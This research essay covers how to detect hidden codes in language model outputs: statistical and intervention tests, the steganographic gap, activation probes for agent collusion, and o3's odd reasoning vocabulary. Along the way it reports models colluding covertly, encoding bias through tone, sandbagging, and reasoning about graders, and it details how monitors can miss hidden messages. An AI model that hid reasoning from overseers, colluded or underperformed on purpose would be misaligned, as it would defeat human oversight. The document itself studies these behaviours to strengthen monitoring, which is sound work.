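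One of the best-known claims came from Elizabeth Wells Gallup. She used a cipher that Bacon had described, in which the printer sets the visible text in two slightly different typefaces. The pattern of typefaces in each group of five printed letters stands for one hidden letter. The cipher works, but Gallup relied on differences between worn and uneven pieces of type, and other people could not reproduce her readings. The Friedmans used the same cipher in their book, with typefaces that a reader could tell apart, to hide the sentence "I did not write the plays. F. Bacon."

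The mathematician Claude Shannon had already shown in 1949 how to calculate when a solution is likely to be unique. Suppose the receiver needs a secret key to read a message, and H(K) is the entropy of the key. Let R be the redundancy of the language, the number of bits per letter by which real text falls short of random letters. The *unicity distance* is

U = H(K) / R

A random letter carries 4.7 bits, while a letter of ordinary English carries roughly 1.5, so R is about 3.2. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits, which gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters. If the text is much shorter than that, several keys will produce sensible messages and nobody can tell which is right, but a sensible message from a much longer text is very unlikely to be an accident.

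The same calculation explains why Gallup's method failed. Suppose a reader can choose freely how to classify four of the five printed letters in each group. The reader then has four bits of choice for every hidden letter, more than the 3.2 bits by which English limits the result. A longer text doesn't help, because the choices grow faster than the evidence. The reader can find sensible messages of any length, and will tend to find the ones they hoped for.

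Someone searching a chatbot's replies for hidden words can have the same freedom. Suppose the search allows 2,000 combinations of starting letter and spacing. Roughly 1,000 of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings are English words, so we would expect the search to find more than 100 of them even if the letters were random. Picking out "yes" or "run" from the results shows only which words interested the searcher.

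### The Bible code

In 1994, the journal *Statistical Science* published a claim that seemed to avoid these problems. Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg looked for words in the Hebrew text of Genesis by reading letters at equal intervals. Such words are common. Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay note in *The Torah Codes* that the four-letter Hebrew word for Torah appears this way 56,769 times in Genesis. Witztum and colleagues therefore tested whether the names of famous rabbis appeared unusually close to their dates of birth or death. The rabbis had lived long after Genesis was written.

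They used a permutation test, pairing the rabbis with one another's dates in 999,999 random ways and comparing the distances with those for the correct dates. The correct pairing ranked close to first, and they reported a significance level of 1 in 60,000 after correcting for having calculated four statistics. They had also used a second list of rabbis, after a referee asked for new data.

The correction did not cover the choices made in preparing the list. A rabbi could have many names, nicknames and acronyms, and there were several ways to write a date in Hebrew. Bar-Hillel and colleagues found that no protocol determined which names went on the list, and that an expert had used his judgement instead. When they replaced the dates on the second list with those in the encyclopedia from which the rabbis were taken, keeping its way of writing them, the correct pairing fell to 360,472nd place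 out of a million.

McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues tested whether this freedom was enough to explain the result in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999). They kept the dates from the second list but chose differently among the rabbis' names, and got a similar result from the Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*. They also found that removing the four rabbis who contributed most weakened the original result from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

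The list could have been tuned, so McKay and colleagues looked for signs that it had been. They varied many small details of the experiment, such as how to measure distance. If the original choices had been made without regard to the result, some changes should have strengthened it and others weakened it. The great majority weakened it, as expected if someone had chosen the details because they strengthened the result. Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg, in *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations*, found the same pattern in a later Bible-code experiment.

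An investigator who suspects a code in a model's output can use this check too, by changing details such as the length of the time window or the treatment of plurals. As another safeguard, they can run the same search on innocent text. Tailor's team did something similar when they looked for unrelated messages in their models' answers and found none. A model, unlike Genesis, can also supply new text on demand, so an investigator who thinks they have found a code can publish the rule, then generate another thousand replies and let somebody else apply the rule to them.

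## Testing a cue by changing it

A rule that still works on a thousand new replies shows that a cue is informative, but it doesn't show that any receiver uses it. Suppose a model writes "harbour" mainly when it has instruction A, and its partner approves 80% of the requests that contain the word and 40% of the others. The partner may be responding to the word, or instruction A may also make the model write longer requests and the partner may be responding to their length. Counting more requests won't separate these explanations if the word and the length always vary together. An experimenter can separate them by changing the word and leaving the rest of the request alone.

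### Messages that nobody reads

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, studied this problem in programs that learn to communicate by trial and error. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages vary with what it has observed or what it is about to do. It shows *positive listening* if the messages it receives change what it does. The researchers found a case where agents unexpectedly signalled even though none of them listened.

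Researchers trained pairs of small neural networks to play games in which the payoffs depended on both players' actions. Both players could see the payoffs, which changed every round. Before acting, they exchanged symbols, with no penalty for sending them. In games with two actions and four symbols, a player's symbol carried about 0.29 bits of information about that player's next action, while random symbols carried almost none.

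Yet the players hardly used the symbols. In 89% of games, changing the symbol a player received made almost no difference to that player's choice. The payoffs already gave the players most of the information they needed to predict each other.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs and replaced every symbol with a random one before delivery, so no player could learn anything from its partner. The symbols each player sent still carried about 0.29 bits of information on its own action. This happened because each player used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so the symbol tended to follow the action. With separate networks for the two choices, the information fell to 0.04 bits.

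The pattern returned when nobody could respond to it, so the symbols were a habit. The researchers suspect that this could happen wherever messages and actions depend on shared layers. A language model computes every token with the same layers, so some of its wording may well reflect its plans by accident too.

Counting can also miss a signal that a receiver does use. Suppose the partner reads a market report, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and takes "harbour" to mean that the report is wrong. It buys after a good report without the word or a bad report with it. If the sender uses the word half the time after either kind of report, the partner buys half the time whether or not the word appears. The mutual information between the word and the purchase is then 0 bits, even though adding or removing the word would reverse every decision.

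Lowe and colleagues propose a measure that would find this signal, the *causal influence of communication*. The experimenter holds the situation fixed, gives the receiver each message the sender might have sent, and records how likely each response is. The measure is the mutual information between message and response in each situation, averaged over situations:

CIC = average over s of Σ p(m|s) p(a|s,m) log₂ [p(a|s,m) / p(a|s)]

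Here s is the situation, m is the message, and a is the receiver's action. The sum runs over all messages and actions. In the market example, CIC is 1 bit.

If changing the cue alters the receiver's behaviour, that can still be weak evidence of a code. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening, where messages affect the receiver's behaviour, a relatively weak demand. A nonsense message that confuses the receiver also changes its behaviour. An experimenter therefore needs to know whether the behaviour changes in the way the suspected code predicts.

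### Deletion

The simplest test is to delete "harbour" from the requests and give them to the partner again. A fall in approvals from 80% to 40% suggests that the word matters, although the partner may be rejecting some requests because the deletion left broken sentences. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on input unlike their training data, even if the missing part contained nothing useful.

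A control helps separate these explanations. The experimenter can delete a different noun from the same sentences, chosen to do similar damage. If approvals fall just as far, the damage probably explains the result. Where researchers train the agents themselves, they can also train new ones without the channel, so that testing without it matches the conditions of training.

If deleting a cue changes nothing, the receiver may still be using the cue when it is present. Skaf's model did not need the letter that recorded the coin's state, presumably because it could work out the state again, but it relied on the letter when there was one.

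If the suspected cue is an omission, such as a missing greeting, the experimenter adds what is missing and checks whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

### Replacement with a synonym

Replacing "harbour" with "port" roughly preserves the sentence's meaning and leaves the other words unchanged. If approvals stay at 80%, the partner is probably responding to the topic rather than the exact word, perhaps because a harbour is relevant to the request. Approvals could also stay at 80% if the sender and receiver use any mention of ships or harbours as their cue.

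If approvals fall to 40%, the exact word seems to matter, as we would expect of a code word. But the partner may have misunderstood the request, because "port" can also mean a drink or a computer socket. Few synonyms match in tone and frequency, too. It is therefore better to try several synonyms and to give the altered requests to a reader outside the suspected arrangement as well. If that reader also approves fewer of them, an ordinary difference in meaning is the likelier cause.

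The wartime censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram ran a test of this kind by accident.

### Swapping in the other cue

The experimenter can also take the wording that the sender uses under instruction A and put it into a request written under instruction B. If the wording is a code, the partner should now treat the B request as an A request, and the reverse swap should have the opposite effect. If the partner's answer changes, unfamiliar text is a less likely explanation here, because the sender normally uses both wordings and there is no obvious reason why damaged text would push the partner towards the answer that the code predicts. In Dineen's incident task, the receiver followed the swapped update in all 160 tests.

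However, swapping a whole message may change more than the code. If A requests also offer a discount, the partner may approve the altered request because of the discount. The experimenter can swap smaller and smaller parts to find the one that matters, but the model may miss a very small change. For example, Gemini still gave the original message after Tailor's team changed one letter of it.

A swap also doesn't show why the sender chose the wording, since a receiver can learn to interpret wording that the sender uses only out of habit. The experimenter can test this by changing the sender's private instruction and keeping everything else the same. If "harbour" appears and disappears as the instruction changes, the instruction causes the word. Telling the sender that its partner ignores the word can then help show whether the sender was using it to reach a goal.

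### Changing the receiver

Finally, the tester can give the unaltered requests to a different reader. If this reader also approves 80% of those with "harbour", outsiders can work out the meaning, either because the word is relevant to the request or because it is a focal point that both readers recognise. If the word doesn't affect the new reader's decisions, the original partner may be using a code, but the new reader may also be less capable or may approve requests on other grounds. The comparison is informative only if the two readers are otherwise alike and it accounts for how well each would have done without the text.

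### The steganographic gap

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a measure called the steganographic gap, which compares how much a text helps different readers with a task. Unlike Cachin's approach, it doesn't require a cover distribution, which nobody has for a model's reasoning because one would first have to know which traces are innocent.

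Let Y be the correct answer to the task, X the material a reader has anyway, and Z the suspect text. U(Y|X) is the best average score the reader can achieve without the text, and U(Y|X,Z) is the best it can achieve with it. The text's *usable information* for that reader is the gain:

I = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X)

Usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on the reader. A letter in French has none for someone who reads only English, even if a French speaker could learn a lot from it.

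The gap compares the receiver with a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Anwar and colleagues call this comparison reader the sentinel. The gap and its normalised form are

Δ = I(receiver) − I(comparison reader)

Δ(normalised) = 1 − I(comparison reader) / I(receiver)

Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the comparison reader's from 50% to 60%. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means that three-quarters of the receiver's gain is unavailable to the comparison reader. The normalised gap is meaningful only if the text improves the receiver's accuracy.

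In Dineen's incident task, the sender's updates raised the accuracy of Sol, the receiver, from 27.5% to 98.8%. A copy of Sol without the shared history was right 26.2% of the time with the same updates, compared with 25% for guessing. The normalised gap is therefore about 0.98, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which wording carried the secret.

### Coin flips with substitute words

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on three models they had trained to track a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in plain language, another used one substitute word for heads and one for tails, and the third used two substitutes for each. The model that wrote a trace was also its receiver, and one of the other two models was the comparison reader.

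| Substitute words in the receiver's reasoning | Substitute words the comparison reader had learned | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two for each side | None | 0.92 |
| Two for each side | One for each side | 0.29 |
| One for each side | None | 0.70 |

When the two readers were the same model, the gap was close to zero. In the row with a gap of 0.29, the trace improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the comparison reader's by 37 (1 − 37/52 ≈ 0.29).

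The comparison readers in the last two rows each lacked two words, but the gaps are very different. The reader that had half the code could probably follow enough of the trace to guess the rest, so counting unknown words would be a poor substitute for testing what a reader can do.

The gap also shrank when the researchers made comparison readers reason for longer about the coded traces, and the readers worked out the substitute words more often. A positive gap therefore shows only that a particular reader, with a particular amount of effort, could not use something in the text.

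### Loan summaries that any reader could use

A model can encode information in its text without producing a positive gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to summarise loan applications and then approve or refuse them using only the summaries. In the training data, every English applicant was refused a loan and every Welsh applicant got one. The researchers penalised explicit mentions of nationality and trained the model to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively. Its decisions then matched the biased data about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the sensible rule of checking whether income exceeded expenses.

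The researchers removed the nationality from the applications and gave them, along with the summaries, to the trained model and to the original, untrained one. Both models predicted the decision with 88% accuracy. The trained model gained 11 percentage points from the summary, but the untrained one gained about 22, because it had done worse without the summary. The normalised gap was −1.

By this measure, the summaries were not steganographic. The tone was still a signal by the definitions used here, because training had rewarded the model for using it to guide its later decision. The tone was also unfair to the English applicants, and a low gap doesn't excuse that. An inspector could expose the unfairness by changing only the nationality in an application and checking whether the tone of the summary changed.

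Neither model could use the summaries to identify an applicant's nationality. Anwar and colleagues note that Farquhar's team, which devised an earlier version of the task, saw a model signal through tone at first, then switch to a private code after much longer training. A gap of zero early in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay at zero.

### Negative gaps and the choice of task

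The gap can also be negative because the comparison reader is weaker than the receiver. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a growing share of the words in a trace with a simple cipher before showing it to the comparison reader. With readers of equal ability, the gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a smaller model as the comparison reader, the gap was negative when most of the trace was still legible, because the smaller model did worse on its own and so had more to gain from the trace.

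Suppose a trace raises a strong receiver's accuracy from 80% to 90% and a weak reader's from 30% to 60%. The receiver gains 10 points and the weak reader gains 30, so the gap is −20 points. The receiver could still have understood a code that the weak reader missed, so a negative gap does not rule out a code.

A more capable comparison reader isn't always a better choice. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, readers based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may share some of the knowledge needed to decode the text. Using several comparison readers makes the result easier to interpret, because a gap that persists with very capable readers is less likely to reflect a lack of ability.

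The result also depends on the task. The cipher changed letters but left numbers alone, so a reader could still find the answer to a mathematics problem from a coded solution, and the gap was near zero. The researchers had also inserted remarks suggesting that the model knew it was being tested. When the task was to detect those remarks, the gap rose sharply as more of the text was in cipher. An auditor who asks only about the mathematics would miss the remarks.

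To use the measure, an auditor must be able to intercept the text, replay it to different readers, and measure their responses in a controlled setting without irreversible consequences. The hidden information must also affect those responses during the test. Reasoning traces usually meet these conditions, but a message that tells an agent to do something next month may not affect responses until the test is over.

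The formula also uses the best score each reader can achieve, but an auditor sees only the score a particular prompt produces. The gap will look too large if the prompt doesn't bring out the comparison reader's best performance, and too small if the receiver deliberately does badly. Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the comparison readers secret, so that the receiver can't tell how far to lower its score to match theirs.

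### Paraphrasing traces and training on them

To test for codes that a model may have learned during reinforcement learning, Anthropic applies the idea of the synonym test to entire reasoning traces. Anwar and colleagues attribute the method to Roger (2025) and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests. They wrote in April 2026 that no other leading developer had publicly reported testing for such codes.

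The tester collects reasoning traces from the trained model and has another model paraphrase them. The tester then trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered traces and another on the paraphrases. Training a model on another model's output is called *distillation*. If the copy trained on the unaltered traces performs better, the paraphrasing may have removed a useful code.

Suppose the copy trained on the originals solves 60% of a set of problems, and the copy trained on the paraphrases solves 52%. The difference might come from a code that paraphrasing removed, but the paraphraser may also have dropped a step of ordinary reasoning or made the text harder to learn from in some other way.

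Equal scores are also hard to interpret. A code can survive paraphrasing, for example if it lies in the choice of what to mention. The copy trained on the originals may also have failed to learn the code, in which case removing it would not lower the copy's score. The model that wrote the traces might still be able to use the code in them.

Two controls would make the outcome more informative. Testers could run the same procedure on traces from before the reinforcement learning, to see how much paraphrasing lowers scores when there is no newly learned code to remove. They could also plant a known code in some traces and check that the test detects it. If it doesn't, equal scores on the real traces are only weak evidence that those traces contain no code.

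The steganographic gap avoids these problems because both readers get the same text and neither has to learn from it. But the auditor needs a suitable comparison reader, which the distillation test doesn't require.

### Reading activations

A monitor with access to a model's internal activations can look for collusion without finding the code in the text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for such monitors. In its main setting, a committee of four agents votes between two options, and in some runs two of the agents secretly agree to push the worse one. The researchers trained probes to tell colluding agents from honest ones by their activations, then combined the scores of all four agents.

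They then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which one player hid information about the cards in casual conversation and another used it to place bets. Each of the 20 collusive runs used a new code. For each of four models, the best way of combining the scores ranked collusive runs above honest ones 99% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the committee task, caught 11 of the 20 collusive runs.

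The near-perfect figures overstate what an operator could expect, because each comes from the method that did best on that model. No method was best across all models and tasks, so an operator would have to choose one without knowing the results. The probes also transferred only partly to environments where agents colluded without instructions. A better monitor would be valuable there, since in one of these environments the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

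Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found larger losses when they tested NARCBench's probe on their own version of the committee task. They added honest groups that resembled colluding ones, such as groups in which some members coordinated privately for a legitimate reason, and they scored each discussion before the vote. The probe's ranking score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught only 7% of collusion attempts.

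Mohsin and Rahman also questioned what the probes detect. In NARCBench, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. A probe trained with the published method did not distinguish colluders from refusers, with a ranking score of 0.46.

Including refusers in the training data raised the score to 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained a note that they had declined, which the probe could have detected instead. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, leaving only what the agents had written, the score fell to 0.61.

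This is a deletion test, so the unfamiliar input may have caused part of the fall. To check, the researchers trained another probe on agents that had all received the same invitation and could choose whether to join. That probe still scored 0.73 after the same deletion. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision itself, but it is hard to use, as the best version of this probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

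Timing can also inflate the results. A simple rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option scored 0.990 without looking at activations, but it could only work after the committee had voted.

Mohsin and Rahman also edited the colluders' activations during writing to erase the pattern their probe detects, and the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. When they erased a random pattern instead, the share was 43%, so general damage doesn't explain the fall. Adding the probe's pattern to refusers didn't make them collude. The pattern seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it alone.

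Probes can respond to a goal even without an instruction. The researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, and the probe distinguished these agents from honest ones with a score of 0.995. At the original alarm threshold, however, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs, so an operator would have to set a new threshold using honest runs from the new setting.

Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model's belief that it was being tested did not appear in its output. The researchers checked these findings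 with other methods.

This training setup is a game between a sender and a receiver. The reward depends on how well the second model reconstructs the activation, and does not directly require the description to be accurate or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code behind a plausible description. Replacing the words with synonyms would help test for this. If the reconstruction became much worse although the meaning stayed the same, the description would be carrying information that a human reader couldn't see.

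Demand for such tools is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

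## A worked case: strange repeated words in reasoning traces

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, sometimes filled its reasoning traces with words that made no obvious sense. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes one trace about how o3's testers would check its work. In it, o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted" and then repeated words such as "overshadows" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another trace, o3 had answered questions wrongly on purpose and was considering whether to admit it. After a similar run of repeats, it wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and then returned to the question.

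Anyone who found these repeated words in a test for deception might suspect a code. They are also a good case for trying out counting and intervention tests, because they arose on their own in ordinary training.

### How common the words are

Schoen and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared how often words appear in o3's traces and in ordinary web text. In the figures 1a3orn reproduces, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in traces about science puzzles as in human text. For "overshadow", the ratio reached about 60,000 on one set of science questions.

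These ratios are large partly because the words are rare elsewhere. If "marinade" made up one word in a million on the web, a ratio of 8,344 would mean about eight uses per thousand words of reasoning. That is still far too many to be chance, but a verbal habit could explain it, as it did ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo says that such words became dramatically more frequent during training. Their meaning was unclear and seemed to vary.

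### Six explanations

1a3orn lists six possible causes, several of which could be at work together:

- *A better language.* The model gives words new senses because these help it reason more efficiently.
- *An accidental by-product.* Training reinforces everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including stumbles that didn't help, much as an athlete may keep wearing the socks he won in.
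- *Context refresh.* The model is stuck on one approach, and a stretch of nonsense puts some distance between the old attempts and the next one.
- *Deliberate concealment.* The model knows that people read its traces and is hiding its thoughts from them.
- *Drift.* Nothing ties the wording to ordinary English, so it wanders, like the speech of people cut off on an island for centuries. The new wording need not be any better than the old.
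- *Conflicting habits.* The model has learned routines that work well separately but clash when one question sets off both. A distracted person who puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge makes this kind of mistake.

The urn game shows how the by-product explanation could work, with luck determining how common a word becomes. Suppose an urn holds one ball for using a word and one for leaving it out, and the word makes no difference to success. Each success adds a ball for whichever the player did. The word's share varies at first, then settles at a level that depends only on luck. Researchers at Meta, quoted in the discussion under 1a3orn's post, saw something similar when they trained a programming model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, once training had reinforced some successful attempts that contained it.

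The explanations predict different results if an experimenter removes the words from a trace and lets the model continue. 1a3orn states the effect of removal for only the first three, but the other predictions follow from what each explanation claims. Replacing the words with meaningless filler of the same length provides a second test:

| Explanation | Accuracy if the words are removed | Accuracy if filler replaces them |
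|---|---|---|
| Better language | Falls a lot | Falls a lot |
| Accidental by-product | Falls slightly or not at all | Falls slightly or not at all |
| Context refresh | Falls somewhat | Stays about the same |
| Deliberate concealment | Falls if the hidden thoughts help with the answer | Falls if the hidden thoughts help with the answer |
| Drift | Falls as much as it would without the equivalent English words | Falls by the same amount |
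| Conflicting habits | Stays the same or rises | Stays the same or rises |

Neither test separates a better language from concealment or drift, because the words have a meaning in all three cases. Translating the words into plain English could help. If the new language is better, the translation should make the reasoning longer or less accurate. If the words have merely drifted, it should do neither. If the model is concealing something, the translation should reveal content that the model had a reason to hide.

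Skaf's model did not need its code letter, but a wrong letter misled it. An experimenter should therefore also swap the strange words for one another. If "illusions" and "vantage" have different meanings, the swap should mislead the model.

1a3orn suggests checking how often each word occurs, which needs no intervention. In human languages, the second most common word occurs roughly half as often as the most common one, the third roughly a third as often, and so on. A functioning new language would probably show a similar pattern. But passing this check would prove little, because typing letters and spaces at random also produces a similar pattern.

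### Fixed phrases and recoverable meanings

Some uses of the words make sense. In one trace, o3 wrote that something "overshadows user instruction" because the developer's instructions outrank the user's. Here "overshadows" clearly means "overrides". According to 凤凰网, Schoen estimates that the words are close to their English sense about a third of the time and too vague to pin down the rest. Schoen also noticed that o3 uses "craft" for turning its private reasoning into an answer for the user.

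Other uses look like fixed phrases. In one set of tests, "marinade" occurred 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Those 100 uses are not separate pieces of evidence that "marinade" means something. If "marinade" nearly always follows "they parted disclaim", it adds almost no information to those three words. The repeated phrase suggests that the words aren't interchangeable filler, since words used only to fill space could appear in any order. But a memorised phrase would also keep its words in the same order.

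Some users put the words into prompts, with mixed results. One asked o3 for a sudoku puzzle and added several of the strange words to the request. o3 ignored them but commented when the user replaced them with words such as "glitch" and "quantum", which seemed to show that o3 treats its own odd vocabulary as meaningless. When another user repeated the "glitch" prompt, o3 mentioned only a more "glitchy feel". That user also tried near-synonyms, such as "renounce" for "disclaim", and o3 barely mentioned those either.

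A glitch is also a more natural puzzle theme than a disclaimer. Users see only a summary of o3's reasoning, which may leave out such remarks. Even without these problems, the result would have shown only how o3 interprets the words in a request, and it could handle them differently in its own reasoning.

Asking the model doesn't help much either. When a user told o3 to work out what eight of the words meant together, it tried ciphers and acrostics and concluded that the phrase was nonsense. It then began repeating the phrase in a loop, without recognising this as the behaviour it was supposed to explain. A model may be able to use a word without being able to say how, so its failure to explain the words doesn't show that they are useless.

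The evidence against deliberate concealment is somewhat better. A model that used "marinade" to hide its thoughts should use it most where people are likely to be checking for bad behaviour. But when o3 faced alignment puzzles, the word was 6,943 times as common as in human text, about 17% lower than the figure for science puzzles. 1a3orn acknowledges that a very consistent model could use the word everywhere to avoid giving itself away, but that would take more control over the trace than models seemed to have when OpenAI tested them in March 2026.

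### Before and after safety training

OpenAI first trained o3 with reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, and later added safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post, OpenAI examined traces from before the safety training. The post is about *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, beyond anything in the scenario it was given.

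Over this stage of training, o3 began to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking its work. It also used "Redwood", apparently from the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. Across five sets of tests, "Redwood" was more common than "OpenAI".

These words would be useful to a monitor because they show when the model is thinking about oversight, but a monitor that searched for words such as "grader" would miss them. They are also harder to spot than "disclaim" or "illusions", because a reader can easily take a word like "scoreboard" in its usual sense. OpenAI found them only through extensive reading by hand. The words that looked most like a code may therefore have been less informative than some that looked ordinary.

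The changes in meaning could reflect either drift or a better language, and the traces don't show which. "Scoreboard" is no shorter than "grader", so using it has no obvious efficiency benefit. Concealment is unlikely, because o3 often wrote openly about being tested in the same traces.

Schoen, who co-wrote both the 2025 paper and the 2026 post, reports that long loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far less common before the safety training. Schoen attributes most of the looping to that training, which included teaching o3 to imitate example traces. OpenAI has released only a few full traces from the earlier stage, so outsiders can't easily check this. If Schoen is right, reward for correct answers gradually changed what some words meant, and the later safety training separately made o3 more likely to get stuck repeating them.

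It would also weaken one of 1a3orn's arguments. 1a3orn sees no way for a model to learn concealment as long as developers don't adjust its behaviour based on what its traces contain. If safety training did shape o3's traces directly, the released model may not meet that condition, although training a model to imitate examples differs from punishing it for incriminating thoughts.

### Gibberish from a badly configured server

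Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, seemed to show that the problem extended well beyond OpenAI's models. One of the models it covered was R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Jose gave R1 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o score how illegible each trace was. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its traces scored above 7. Some contained a jumble of unrelated words and fragments.

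nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code on the same questions but sent them to a different company's servers. The average fell to 2.30 and no trace scored above 5. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision.

The second company's copy of R1 was also wrong less often, 28.8% of the time compared with 40.3% for the first company's. On the questions where the first company's traces had been least legible, the second company's copy was wrong 48% of the time and the first's 78%. That comparison somewhat favours the second company, because it selects questions on which the first did badly, perhaps partly through bad luck. But the second company's copy also did better overall, which suggests that the first company had set up the model incorrectly.

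Jose found the re-run convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims. The servers were the cause, not the model, as with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace. This explanation is much less plausible for o3, because OpenAI runs o3 itself and the same few words recur across different tests.

The re-run also makes the best-known deletion experiment in this area harder to interpret. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, cite Jose's finding that removing the illegible parts of traces considerably harmed performance. They infer that the text was useful to the models even though people couldn't read it. Jose still thinks the models got some use out of it, but this is hard to judge if faulty servers produced part of the text.

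Unfamiliar input may also explain part of the loss, as Jose had warned before the paper came out. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, a trace's legibility had very little overall link to whether its answer was correct.

### What a deletion test would need

Deleting "marinade", "illusions" and the other odd words from o3's own traces would be far more informative, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Outsiders can't run it, because OpenAI doesn't release o3's weights or show users its full reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b would have been a convenient substitute, but Schoen's team did not find the strange vocabulary in its traces.

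The test would need careful controls, because even ordinary reasoning steps can sometimes be removed with little effect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on a study in which removing half of the apparent reasoning steps barely affected performance. So if o3 did almost as well without "marinade", that wouldn't show that the word contributed unusually little.

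Deleting earlier reasoning can even improve an agent's score. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested agents that normally keep their earlier reasoning in the context as they work through long, multi-step tasks. On a set of 80 tasks, the agents scored 0.627 with all of their reasoning and 0.718 when a program deleted the earlier reasoning. A method that chose which parts to delete raised the score to 0.738.

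The effects were also erratic. Deleting 10% of the reasoning tokens at random cut the total text the agents processed by 60.5%, while deleting 20% cut it by only 44.0%. A small change early in a task can lead an agent to use a different tool and take different steps from then on. An experimenter would therefore have to repeat each deletion many times, including the control deletions of ordinary words.

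### Text that helps without carrying a message

Removing the strange words could lower accuracy even if they meant nothing. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next token. Extra tokens give it more positions at which to compute, and the answer can draw on the results. *Filler tokens* are repeated or empty text that helps in this way. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) lists Pfau and colleagues (2024) among those who suggested that they extend what a model can compute.

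More recent tests found large effects on some tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) added filler (dots, numbers or letters) between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and that of Kimi K2 from 18.4% to 36.4%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model hadn't yet processed the question. A large Qwen model improved only from 43% to 47% on one task and not at all on another.

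If "marinade" works like this, it helps o3 but carries no message for a reader to decode. The useful computation would happen in the model's activations while it writes the word, so a monitor that reads the trace would miss that computation, however well it understood the vocabulary.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published traces from OpenAI's later model GPT-5 that contained runs of dots, nearly all exactly 16 dots long. Because the length rarely varied, it can't have carried much information. The dots could still have given the model time to calculate, or they could equally have served no purpose.

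Some fillers work better than others, which complicates the replacement test. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested several kinds on a Qwen model. All helped with counting variables, but none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, where the model was already right about 90% of the time, Fibonacci numbers improved accuracy slightly, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut it almost to zero. Some fillers apparently push the model into a different kind of behaviour.

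So if o3 did worse when dots replaced "marinade", the dots themselves might be the cause. An experimenter would have to try several fillers, after checking how each one affects ordinary traces. In the tests with Qwen, filler also never helped as much as written reasoning. A long loop of "illusions" is therefore probably a poor use of o3's tokens, unless the model can't produce anything better at that point.

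### Whether drift is the default

Researchers disagree about what these words imply for other models. Schoen argued in 2026 that words will change meaning in this way unless a developer acts to prevent it. If training rewards only correct answers, nothing keeps the reasoning readable. Schoen compared the result to notes typed hastily on a phone, which make sense only to the person who wrote them. The claim is that familiar words acquire new senses, which doesn't require a whole new language.

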